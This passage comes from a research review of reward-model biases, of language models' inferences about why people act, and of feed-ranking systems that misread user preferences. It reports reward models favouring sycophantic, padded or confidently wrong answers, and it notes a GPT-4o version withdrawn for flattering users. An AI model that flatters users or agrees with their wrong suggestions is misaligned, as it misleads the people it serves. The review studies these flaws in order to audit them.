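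All five correlations are positive, so they don't reveal the overcorrection. They come from different prompts than the mathematics test, so they don't strictly contradict it, but an auditor who relied on them would conclude that the newer models still favour length. Part of each correlation may come from pooling prompts, because some questions call for long answers that also earn high scores. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation was only 0.10.

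A fairly small language model wrote the padding for the mathematics test, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to clumsy or mistaken additions.

### Confident tone and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues also tested the effect of hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. They argue that a reward model able to judge the question should score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Someone who gives a wrong answer is more honest if they admit some doubt.

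The reward models mostly scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong answers. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, Skywork-Llama-8B, the top-ranked model, scored the hedged answer higher only 0.7% of the time. The one clear exception was the Allen Institute's model, which usually scored the hedged answer higher on one set of general-knowledge questions. Hedging only the correct answer also reduced how often the five models scored it above a wrong answer, by 9 to 31 percentage points (23 on average).

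The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model had ranked the answers correctly. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly, and 98.6% of the time on questions it had got wrong. This makes it harder to defend the scores by arguing that confidence is appropriate when the answer is clear.

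To test agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues added a sentence to each question, written as the user, that suggested an answer. They counted only questions for which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so a wrong suggestion should not change which answer scores highest.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
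|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The DeBERTa model abandoned the correct answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it (second column), so its scores seem unstable under any change to the question. Instability cannot explain the first-column result for the Allen Institute's model, which almost never abandoned a correct answer that the user had suggested.

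This tendency to agree with or flatter the user is called *sycophancy*. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that reward models sometimes scored a sycophantic answer above a correct one, and that people sometimes preferred the sycophantic answer too when it was convincingly written. The newer models in the table do better than the older one, but the problem has persisted through several generations of training data. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

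### When the wrong answer looks better

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models favour style over substance. It contains 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer has a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

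Pairing every style of correct answer with every style of incorrect answer gives nine comparisons. In the "easy" ones the correct answer is longer or has more formatting, in the "normal" ones the styles match, and in the "hard" ones the incorrect answer is longer or has more formatting.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, best overall in 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
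| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, as Wang and colleagues trained it in 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the richer style. The best reward model of 2024 did slightly worse than chance on these comparisons, and on the mathematics ones it was right only 28.4% of the time. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the wrong answer had the richer style. A high score on the hard comparisons therefore does not show that a model ignores style, so its scores on the easy, normal and hard comparisons need to be read together.

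The restyling also changed the answers' content. Short versions of the general-knowledge answers averaged 40 tokens (words or parts of words), while the versions with Markdown averaged more than 400. GPT-4o produced the short versions by summarising, so they left out detail. A reader might reasonably value that detail, but not enough to excuse an answer they knew was wrong.

The model that Wang and colleagues trained on a 2024 Skywork dataset shows much the same pattern as the best model of that year. Newer data seem to have made a large difference. A table in *Skill-RM* (2026) gives Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B an overall score of 92.8%, compared with 70.1% for the best model in 2024. The overall score is the average of the easy, normal and hard scores, so even if the model scored 100% on easy and normal, it must have scored at least 3 × 92.8 − 200 = 78.4% on hard.

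Fein and colleagues call this model Skywork-Llama-8B. It does very well on RM-Bench, but it penalised padding in their mathematics test and agreed with nearly a third of the wrong suggestions. Evidently, fixing the biases that a well-known benchmark measures does not fix the others.

### How often an edit changes the verdict

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. It covers 12 biases, nine of which apply to reward models. They started from pairs of answers that people had compared. For most of the biases, a language model then added a potentially biasing property to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. A second language model discarded any pair in which the edit seemed to have changed which answer was better. Zhou and colleagues report how many of a reward model's correct verdicts became wrong after the edit.

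| Property added to the worse answer | Earlier Skywork model | Skywork-Llama-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 22.2% | 15.5% | 38.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 46.8% | 20.4% | 35.2% |
| Assertive tone | 21.6% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| Agreement or flattery | 13.6% | 13.7% | 19.8% |

The second generation of the Skywork model did much better than the first on formatting and tone, but no better on flattery. Making the worse answer longer reversed 38% of the Allen Institute model's correct verdicts, although the same model penalised long solutions in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test. The effect of length seems to depend on the kind of question or on what the extra words contain.

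These percentages exaggerate the bias because they count only verdicts that changed from correct to wrong. Any edit shifts a score slightly, so some close verdicts will flip by chance. Across all nine biases, edits turned 288 of Skywork-Llama-8B's correct verdicts wrong and 243 of its wrong verdicts correct. The net loss was 45 verdicts out of 3,004, or 1.5 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. For most of the other judges whose flips Zhou and colleagues compared, harmful changes clearly outnumbered helpful ones, so the biases are real, but the best reward models are probably less biased than these percentages suggest.

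The tests for gender and race bias need similar caution. Zhou and colleagues added a statement of identity, such as "I am a woman", to the better answer, and this reversed 15% to 55% of the reward models' correct verdicts. Such a statement is out of place in a chatbot's answer whatever the identity. Repeating the test with an equally irrelevant sentence about the weather instead would show how much of the effect comes from irrelevance and how much from gender or race.

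### Has the model misread the rater?

A reward model can give higher scores to answers with a property such as flattery for three reasons. The raters may have chosen answers because they were accurate, and the model picked up the flattery that happened to accompany them. The raters may have wanted accuracy but found flattering answers more convincing, so the model learned their mistake. Or they may have enjoyed the flattery and would stand by their choice.

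The first two are both motive misattribution, since in neither case did the raters choose an answer because they wanted flattery. In the second case, however, the model predicts their choices correctly, just as the observer of the vending machine with swapped labels predicted which button the customer would press. An audit that compares a reward model with people's choices will therefore miss it. Two questions about an edited pair of answers would separate the three cases:

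| What happened | Do people choose the version with the property? | Do they still choose it when they know all the relevant facts? | Motive misattribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread the raters | No | No | Yes |
| The raters made a mistake and the model copied it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The raters wanted the property | Yes | Yes | No |

Correlations answer neither question. Rescoring an edited answer does not answer them either, because no people take part. RM-Bench and the mathematics test come closer to answering them, since one answer is known to be wrong and few raters would knowingly choose a wrong solution for its layout. That makes the third case unlikely, but the first two remain possible because a rater might also have missed the error.

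In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used 100 pairs of answers for each of five properties: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They made one answer in each pair stronger in the property, using Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting twice. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

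For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' scores went against the majority's choice more than half the time. The models scored jargon and vague claims higher much more often than people chose them. The preference for jargon may have come from the training data, where raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. This may be because experts use more jargon and also know more. When the researchers isolated the effect of jargon, people no longer favoured it. This is the best evidence in any of these audits that a reward model learned a preference its raters did not have.

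With lists, by contrast, the reward models scored the version with a list higher about as often as people chose it, and disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of pairs. Raters in the training data had also chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. For the short questions in this study, the higher scores for lists seem to match what people choose. People may choose lists because they are easier to read, or because they mistake tidy presentation for careful thought.

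The sycophancy result is harder to interpret. People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models scored it higher slightly less often. On average, then, the models did not reward flattery more than people did, but they were poor at predicting when people would prefer it. They disagreed with the majority on 41% of the pairs, while random guessing would disagree on about 50%. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the models may have been no better than chance.

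Two features of the study weaken its conclusions about jargon and vagueness. The people who judged the edited pairs were not the raters who supplied the training data, and the two groups may have had different preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that isolating a property makes it more noticeable. Someone comparing two answers that differ mainly in their use of technical terms may object to jargon they would have accepted in ordinary reading.

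Some biases are easier to classify without asking anyone. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer between options A, B, C and D in multiple-choice mathematics problems, and each reward model's accuracy varied with the position, with a standard deviation between 8 and 28 percentage points. Raters are very unlikely to want the correct answer to be in a particular position. They may not have caused this bias, since a reward model starts out as a language model and could have inherited it.

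People are also unlikely to want, on reflection, an AI to agree with a wrong sum, but they may want it to agree with them about matters of taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a prompt asking whether modern art was "just lazy", and someone who asks that may want company more than a balanced assessment. Raters' preference against hedging probably involves mistakes, because a rater who can't check an answer may rely on a confident tone, which is often a sign of knowledge.

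Length could belong to any of the three cases, depending on the prompt. A person who asks for a recipe wants quantities and cooking times, which a longer answer is more likely to include. A person who asks for the capital of Peru wants a short answer. A reward model that has learned an overall preference for longer answers will score a long reply about Peru too highly, but if a developer removes that preference entirely, the model may score a detailed recipe too low.

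None of these audits tested whether raters favoured a property of an answer, such as its length, by mistake or because they wanted it. An auditor could show people a pair of answers, record their choice, then point out the factual errors or explain that the longer answer adds no information, and ask them to choose again. People who switch were making a mistake, and those who don't probably want the property. The test would need careful wording, because telling people that an answer is padded may pressure them to reject it.

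## Tests of language models asked why a person acted

A language model can state why a person acted, whereas a reward model only scores answers, so auditors have to work out what its scores imply about the raters. People now use language models to judge disputes, simulate survey participants and work as personal assistants, all of which involve saying why someone acted. The right answer depends on the job. A simulated survey participant should give the reason that people would give, even if it is wrong, whereas a judge or an assistant should give the true reason. Most tests so far compare models with people, which is the right comparison only for simulated participants.

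### A physician who reports a colleague

In a story by Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues, a physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for services that nobody provided. Another physician, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, a regulator or a national newspaper. Each participant read one version and used a six-point scale to rate Dr Bauer's moral character and how much Dr Bauer wanted to do the right thing, help others, gain an advantage or harm others.

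Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared ratings from two groups of 125 and 742 participants with ratings from five language models. They told the models to answer as members of the German public, varying the age and gender between runs, and collected 200 sets of ratings for each version of the story that each group had read.

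The models mostly agreed with people about Dr Bauer's character. Across the four versions, each model's average character ratings correlated with the smaller group's at 0.90 to 0.95 and with the larger group's at 0.75 to 0.94. But a correlation based on only four averages can be high even when a model barely distinguishes two of the versions. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation was 0.92, even though it rated a silent Dr Bauer and one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08.

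The models agreed with people much less about motives. The table shows how much the average ratings rose or fell when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human ratings are from the smaller group.

| Rating | People | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +2.61 |
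| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.31 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −3.07 |
| Harming others | +0.66 | +0.26 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.38 |

People saw a physician who reported the fraud as more dutiful than a silent one, but no more eager to help and somewhat more hostile. All five models rated the reporting physician as more eager to help. The human figure for helping has a margin of error of about half a point, so Llama's increase of 0.65 is only just outside it, while the other four models' increases are far outside it.

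Some of this gap may come from the wording. The questionnaire asked whether Dr Bauer wanted to "help others" without saying whom. Someone who keeps quiet about a colleague's fraud is helping the colleague, and people may have counted that while the models counted only help to patients or the public. But this would not explain why the models' ratings for wanting to harm others were also lower than people's, by an average of 1.07 points over all the versions.

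Hostility also affected the models' judgements of character less than it affected people's. The more people thought Dr Bauer wanted to harm someone, the lower they rated Dr Bauer's character, by 0.13 to 0.15 points for each extra point of hostility. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. Wu and Dreher advise caution because many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort such comparisons.

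The ages and genders given to the models made little difference to their ratings. Two hundred runs of a model are therefore more like one respondent answering 200 times than like a sample of the public. Wu and Dreher also used only one story and did not preregister their analysis.

### Is the hostile motive missing or held back?

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave the same story to four newer models in October 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated helping others higher as a motive than people did (by 0.59 to 1.59 points), and rated self-interest (by 0.10 to 1.46) and harming others (by 0.08 to 1.71) lower. Their ratings for duty were close to people's, except that they were 0.47 to 1.21 points higher when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper.

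A model that gives a low rating for hostility may not have inferred any, or it may have inferred some and left it out of the rating, perhaps because its training discouraged it from accusing people who report fraud. To find out which, Wu and Shi examined the internal workings of Gemma 4 12B, which they could inspect because the model is open. Gemma also rated Dr Bauer's motives as more virtuous and less malicious than people did when Dr Bauer reported the fraud. When Dr Bauer stayed silent, Gemma gave lower ratings than people did for all four motives, so it did not simply rate everyone more favourably.

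A language model processes text by converting it into long lists of numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to recognise some property of the text from those numbers. Wu and Shi trained a probe for each motive, using short texts about 70 everyday events. Each event had four versions that differed only in the stated motive. Wu and Shi then applied the probes at the point where Gemma was about to rate Dr Bauer.

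They put the probe's reading and Gemma's rating on a common scale. A value of 1 is the level for texts that state the motive, and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. They treated duty and harming others as opposites, and likewise helping others and self-interest. These are the results when Dr Bauer reported the fraud within the hospital:

| Motive | Probe's reading | Gemma's rating |
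|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Harming others | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For self-interest and harming others, the readings and ratings did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that Gemma attributed these motives more strongly than its ratings showed. The ratings for duty and helping others were much higher than the readings. Gemma even rated duty higher for Dr Bauer than for people in texts that stated duty as the motive.

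When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the probe's reading for hostility rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, which shows that the probe could detect that motive. However, a probe finds only one kind of pattern, so Gemma may have had information about hostility in some other form even when the reading was near zero. The results also do not show whether the Claude models work in the same way.

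Wu and Shi also altered Gemma's internal numbers to make them more like those for texts about hostility. A large enough change raised the average rating for harming others to the human level. It nearly did the same for self-interest, but it also raised the rating for helping others, which was already too high. None of the adjustments they tried reproduced the whole pattern of human ratings.

### Motives in the model's own words

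A questionnaire lists motives that a reader might not have thought of. In another of Brotzeller and colleagues' experiments, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and then explained in their own words why he stayed silent or reported it. For each version of this story, Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times.

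Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people named a hostile motive, such as revenge or a wish to embarrass the colleagues, compared with 0% to 1% of Gemma's completions. When Stephan reported the matter within the company, 87% of Gemma's completions mentioned concern for others, compared with 49% of people's answers. When he stayed silent, all of Gemma's completions gave self-interest as a reason, as did 81% of people's answers.

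The two tasks differed. Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion, which left less room for a second motive, and the opening words suit some motives better than others. People rarely say that someone "wanted to" have a duty, which may be why Gemma mentioned duty about half as often as people did when Stephan reported the matter to the company or the regulator. But "wanted to get back at them" fits the sentence, so the wording does not explain why hostility was missing.

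Gemma gave a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of completions when Stephan had a grudge against the colleagues in the story. With a sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair instead, the figure stayed between 0% and 7%.

It can be reasonable to suspect hostility even when the story does not mention a grudge. Suppose one employee in ten resents their colleagues and would always report them, while the rest would report them half the time. Then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or 18%, of the employees who report their colleagues resent them. An observer who considers resentment only when it is mentioned will overlook these employees.

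An observer who learns of a grudge can also make the opposite mistake and blame every report on it. In the same example, half of the employees with a grudge would have reported their colleagues anyway, as other employees do, so the observer would be wrong about that half. Wu and Shi did not show the grudge version to people, so it is unclear whether Gemma's 55% to 93% is too high.

### Assuming that people choose better than they do

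The whistleblower tests concern what models assume people want, whereas Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested what models assume about how people choose. In the first part, models predicted which of two options a person would take. For example, the person might choose between $5 for certain and an even chance of $12 or nothing. The gamble is worth $6 on average, but many people would take the $5.

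Liu and colleagues used 9,831 such problems with records of people's choices. Those choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the option that was worth more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that option but only 0.61 with the actual choices. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

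Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 comes from how Liu and colleagues measured it. Each prediction named a single option, whereas the human figures were the shares of people who chose each option, and shares can't match an all-or-nothing rule as closely as single choices can. But when they asked the models to predict the shares instead, the correlations with the better option fell only slightly.

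The second part reversed the task. Models compared the 47 choices from Jern, Lucas and Kemp's experiment and judged which ones suggested most strongly that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with the ranking from a model that assumes nearly rational choice. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation with people's ranking was 0.87.

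GPT-4o was therefore poor at predicting what people do but very good at reproducing what people infer from each other's choices. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because people, like the model, expect others to be more rational than they really are. If so, a model can seem perceptive because it makes the same mistake as its users. Suppose someone takes the $5 because they are afraid of getting nothing. An observer who assumes that people choose the option worth more on average has to find another reason, such as an urgent need for $5, and a human reader may find that reason convincing.

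Liu and colleagues did not have people predict others' choices between the gambles, so they could not compare the size of the two errors. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people's predictions of others' choices between gambles were closer to the average values than the actual choices were.

These were models from 2024. Economists at HSE University and the University of Lausanne later tested several models, some of them newer, in a game where players pick a number from 0 to 100. In the usual version, whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice 33. If everyone worked that out, the best choice would be 22, and so on down to 0. Most people stop after a step or two, so a player who expects them to continue picks too low a number. According to HSE University's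 *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost for this reason. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick among them. The task differed from Liu and colleagues', but the error was in the same direction.

Research on more recent models has mostly studied the models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering consistently chose the option with the highest expected gain unless told otherwise. Such models may be unsuitable as simulated participants, but the finding does not show how they predict people will behave.

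A model that makes the same choices as people may make them for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine errand. Every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was presented as a treat, as one would expect of people.

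According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. They varied prices and descriptions to test whether this was also true of ten of the models. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type. A company that simulated its customers with these models might correctly predict that calling jam a treat sells more of the expensive kind, but wrongly conclude that it could also raise the price. Sun and colleagues did not test people, so the comparison relies on the theory being right about them.

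### Motives inferred from days of computer use

Zhao and colleagues could ask their participants whether an inference about them was right, whereas the people in these stories and choice problems were mostly invented or anonymous. Their system is meant to overcome what Jon Kleinberg and colleagues call the inversion problem, in which an AI system models people's behaviour but not their mental states. It took screenshots of participants' computers for at least four days. Language models then turned the screenshots into factual observations, looked for patterns and contradictions within each day, and combined the results across days into statements about each participant's motives.

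Nine participants rated each statement's accuracy and depth from −3 to 3. Of their 174 ratings, half were for the new system's statements and half for those of an earlier system that mainly records facts. The earlier system recorded that one participant was applying for a PhD, while the new one inferred that the same participant was decisive when helping others but avoided decisions about their own career.

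| Statements | Mean depth | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | −0.37 | 1.72 |
| New system | 1.17 | 1.30 |

The gain in depth was large and statistically significant, while the loss in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.08). The figures are still consistent with a loss of up to about 0.9 points, so Zhao and colleagues' claim that the new system provides depth without sacrificing accuracy is too strong.

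The mean rating also does not show how many of the inferred motives were wrong, which matters if an assistant acts on them. If participants gave every statement a 1 or a 2, none was wrong. If they gave the right ones 3 and the wrong ones −1, about 42% were wrong.

Participants described several kinds of error. The system inferred that one participant browsed social media and booked personal appointments when she felt pressure at work, but she said this read too much into things she did without thinking. Another said the system's statements about her reflected who she was during spring break, the only time it had observed her. A third agreed that cooking with friends competed with his research but not that this was a problem. The statement still made him wonder, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?"

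The study measured depth by asking participants whether a statement revealed "something important about who I am, not just what I do", which is different from asking whether it identified a motive. This question favours explanations based on character, even when the situation explains the behaviour better, so a system optimised for high depth scores could develop its own correspondence bias. "She has three deadlines this week" may be the true reason a student used a chatbot for her homework, but it would probably get a low depth score.

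In a second test, 12 other participants rated actions that an AI agent could take for them on a scale from 1 to 7. Actions based on the inferred motives scored 4.60 for addressing participants' underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on facts about the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This suggests that the inferences were useful for addressing those needs, although the test still relied on participants' own judgement of what they needed.

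### What an inferred motive can be checked against

Dr Bauer is fictional, so nobody can say which motives are right. If a researcher wants to replace survey participants with a language model, any difference from people's ratings is an error. But when a hospital wants a model to assess a real complaint, the difference shows only that people and the model can't both be right. People may be too suspicious of whistleblowers, or the models may be too charitable.

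Writers can at least specify some of the facts in a story. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a general who orders a strike on an abandoned building without knowing that workers are inside. The story states what the general knew, so a model that assumed the general knew about the workers would be wrong. How much blame the general deserves is a matter of judgement, and the researchers relied on two psychology experts to decide it. The experts gave the same answer to 86.8% of the questions, and the researchers discarded the questions on which they disagreed. The 32 models tested agreed with the experts only partly, though larger models agreed more. The test measures judgements of blame and responsibility, not motives.

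Real people don't always report their motives accurately. Some have a reason to mislead. A whistleblower who acted out of spite, for example, would probably claim to have acted out of duty. Others are sincerely mistaken. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

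Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own choices by working out what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way. In several experiments, outsiders gave much the same explanations as the people who had made the choices. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people explain themselves, so when a user agrees with a motive the model suggests, both may be relying on the same popular theory, and both may be wrong.

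Self-reports still have value. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know many private facts about themselves, such as what they were paying attention to and what they planned to do. The student knows whether she had a deadline and whether she wanted to learn the subject, but she is less likely to know whether fear of failure made her put off the work. Users are therefore better at checking simple inferences than deep ones, so a high accuracy rating is weaker evidence for the deep inferences that Zhao and colleagues' system is designed to produce.

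People also tend to accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving all his students the same text, which each believed was a personal assessment. On average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples of an accurate inference was that a participant pursued many commitments without a single clear focus, which is true of many students. Having participants also rate statements written about other people would show how much of the accuracy rating comes from descriptions that fit almost anyone.

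Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a similar comparison. A system might predict a choice correctly but give a believable reason that had nothing to do with the choice. To rule this out, researchers could compare the system's explanations with those of a second system that knows only what the person chose and invents a reason. If people find the two systems' explanations equally convincing, their approval is not evidence that the first system found the real reason.

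Wang also recommends tests that change the supposed cause. If the student hands her homework to a chatbot because she lacks time, she should do more of it herself when she gets an extra week to finish. If she doesn't, lack of time was probably not the main reason, even if she and the assistant both thought it was.

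## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots in use

Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots record what millions of people click, watch and rate, but rarely why they do it.

### The smart pantry

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a common mismatch in which a system predicts behaviour but its makers want to know a mental state that the data do not contain. They call this an inversion problem because the makers must work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state. Similarly, a submarine crew can work out the distance to an object from the time a sound takes to return, but only if it knows how fast sound travels in the water.

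Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The milk never runs out, and the pantry sometimes orders something new that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to keep only a few small bags in the house for that reason. The pantry detects that the Doritos always get eaten, so it orders larger bags, and then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to.

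Better prediction would not help. Suppose the pantry predicts that the owner will finish any bag within a day and is right 90% of the time. Extra sensors might raise this to 99%, and the pantry would then order Doritos with more confidence. The best evidence of what the owner wanted was the habit of buying small bags, which resembles the detour that Evans and colleagues' simulated agent took to avoid the doughnut shop. Once the pantry does the shopping, the owner no longer chooses a bag size, so the pantry gets no more of this evidence.

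Systems trained on experts' decisions have the same problem. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that learns to predict their diagnoses will also learn from those they made when tired, and its training data usually don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

Whether a system has an inversion problem depends on what its makers are trying to achieve. The pantry's maker wants satisfied customers who will buy another pantry. A company that only wanted people to eat more would not have this problem. This complicates the evidence from social media, because companies that sell advertising make more money when people stay longer. A feed may be full of angry posts because the company has misread its users, or because it understands them well enough and wants to keep them on the site.

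### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with what its users said they wanted to see. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. The researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, while a browser extension hid the page. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

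The table shows how the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| What participants judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like this one, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political group the author opposes | +0.24 |
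| The reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |

Overall, Twitter's engagement ranking served people's stated wishes very slightly better than chronological order, but it did worse on politics. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a company that judged success by time spent would have concluded that users preferred it.

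Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers caution that a platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, including civil tweets from opponents that were missing from this sample.

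Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest that some people who engage with posts they don't want are objecting to them. They studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Participants reported their personal values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, and a language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. Participants' values correlated at 0.30 with the values common in those posts, but at −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted.

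The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to showed almost no match (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Code that Twitter published in 2023 nevertheless gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum, 7 replies would count for more than twice as much as 93 likes (189 against 93). If many of the replies say "this is wrong", the system will treat disagreement as interest and show people more posts they disagree with.

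That would be a clear case of motive misattribution in a system used by millions. But Epstein and colleagues did not test the mechanism by experiment, and their evidence about replies is thin. Of the 961 interactions they analysed from 149 people, only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. The weights may also have changed between 2023 and the study.

### Quick choices and careful ones

People may also click without thinking. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, asked whether algorithms trained on quick choices pick up biases that people don't show when they choose carefully. Participants chose four films to watch from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender but was unrelated to the film. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while the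 others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock.

The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same people.

| Participants | Pace | Extra chance of choosing a film recommended by someone from their own group | Advantage of those films in the algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people | Unrushed | 1.4 percentage points | about 1 place |
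| 981 people | Rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 places |
| 753 white men | Unrushed | 0.8 percentage points | 1.9 places |
| 753 white men | Rushed | 0.5 percentage points | 3.3 places |

The first experiment fits the theory, but the difference between rushed and unrushed choices was only 1.7 points. When Agan and colleagues registered a larger experiment in 2025, they calculated that even with 1,600 participants they could reliably detect only a difference of 2.1 points or more. The first result could therefore be due to chance. In the second experiment, neither preference was statistically significant, and the rushed men favoured their own group slightly less than the others did.

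The algorithm trained on the rushed men's choices nevertheless showed the larger bias. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many choices, which removes noise and makes a small bias easier to detect, but this doesn't explain why the order of the two conditions reversed. An algorithm also learns any chance pattern in its training data, and a significance test on its rankings won't reveal that the pattern arose by chance.

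Their audit of Facebook is stronger evidence that a ranking can depart from what people say they want. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens with an interviewer and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see posts by people that appeared among the first 60 in their News Feed. Among posts that users said they wanted equally, those by people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. In India, where the audit covered 200 users and compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places. Yet users' ratings showed almost no preference for their own group.

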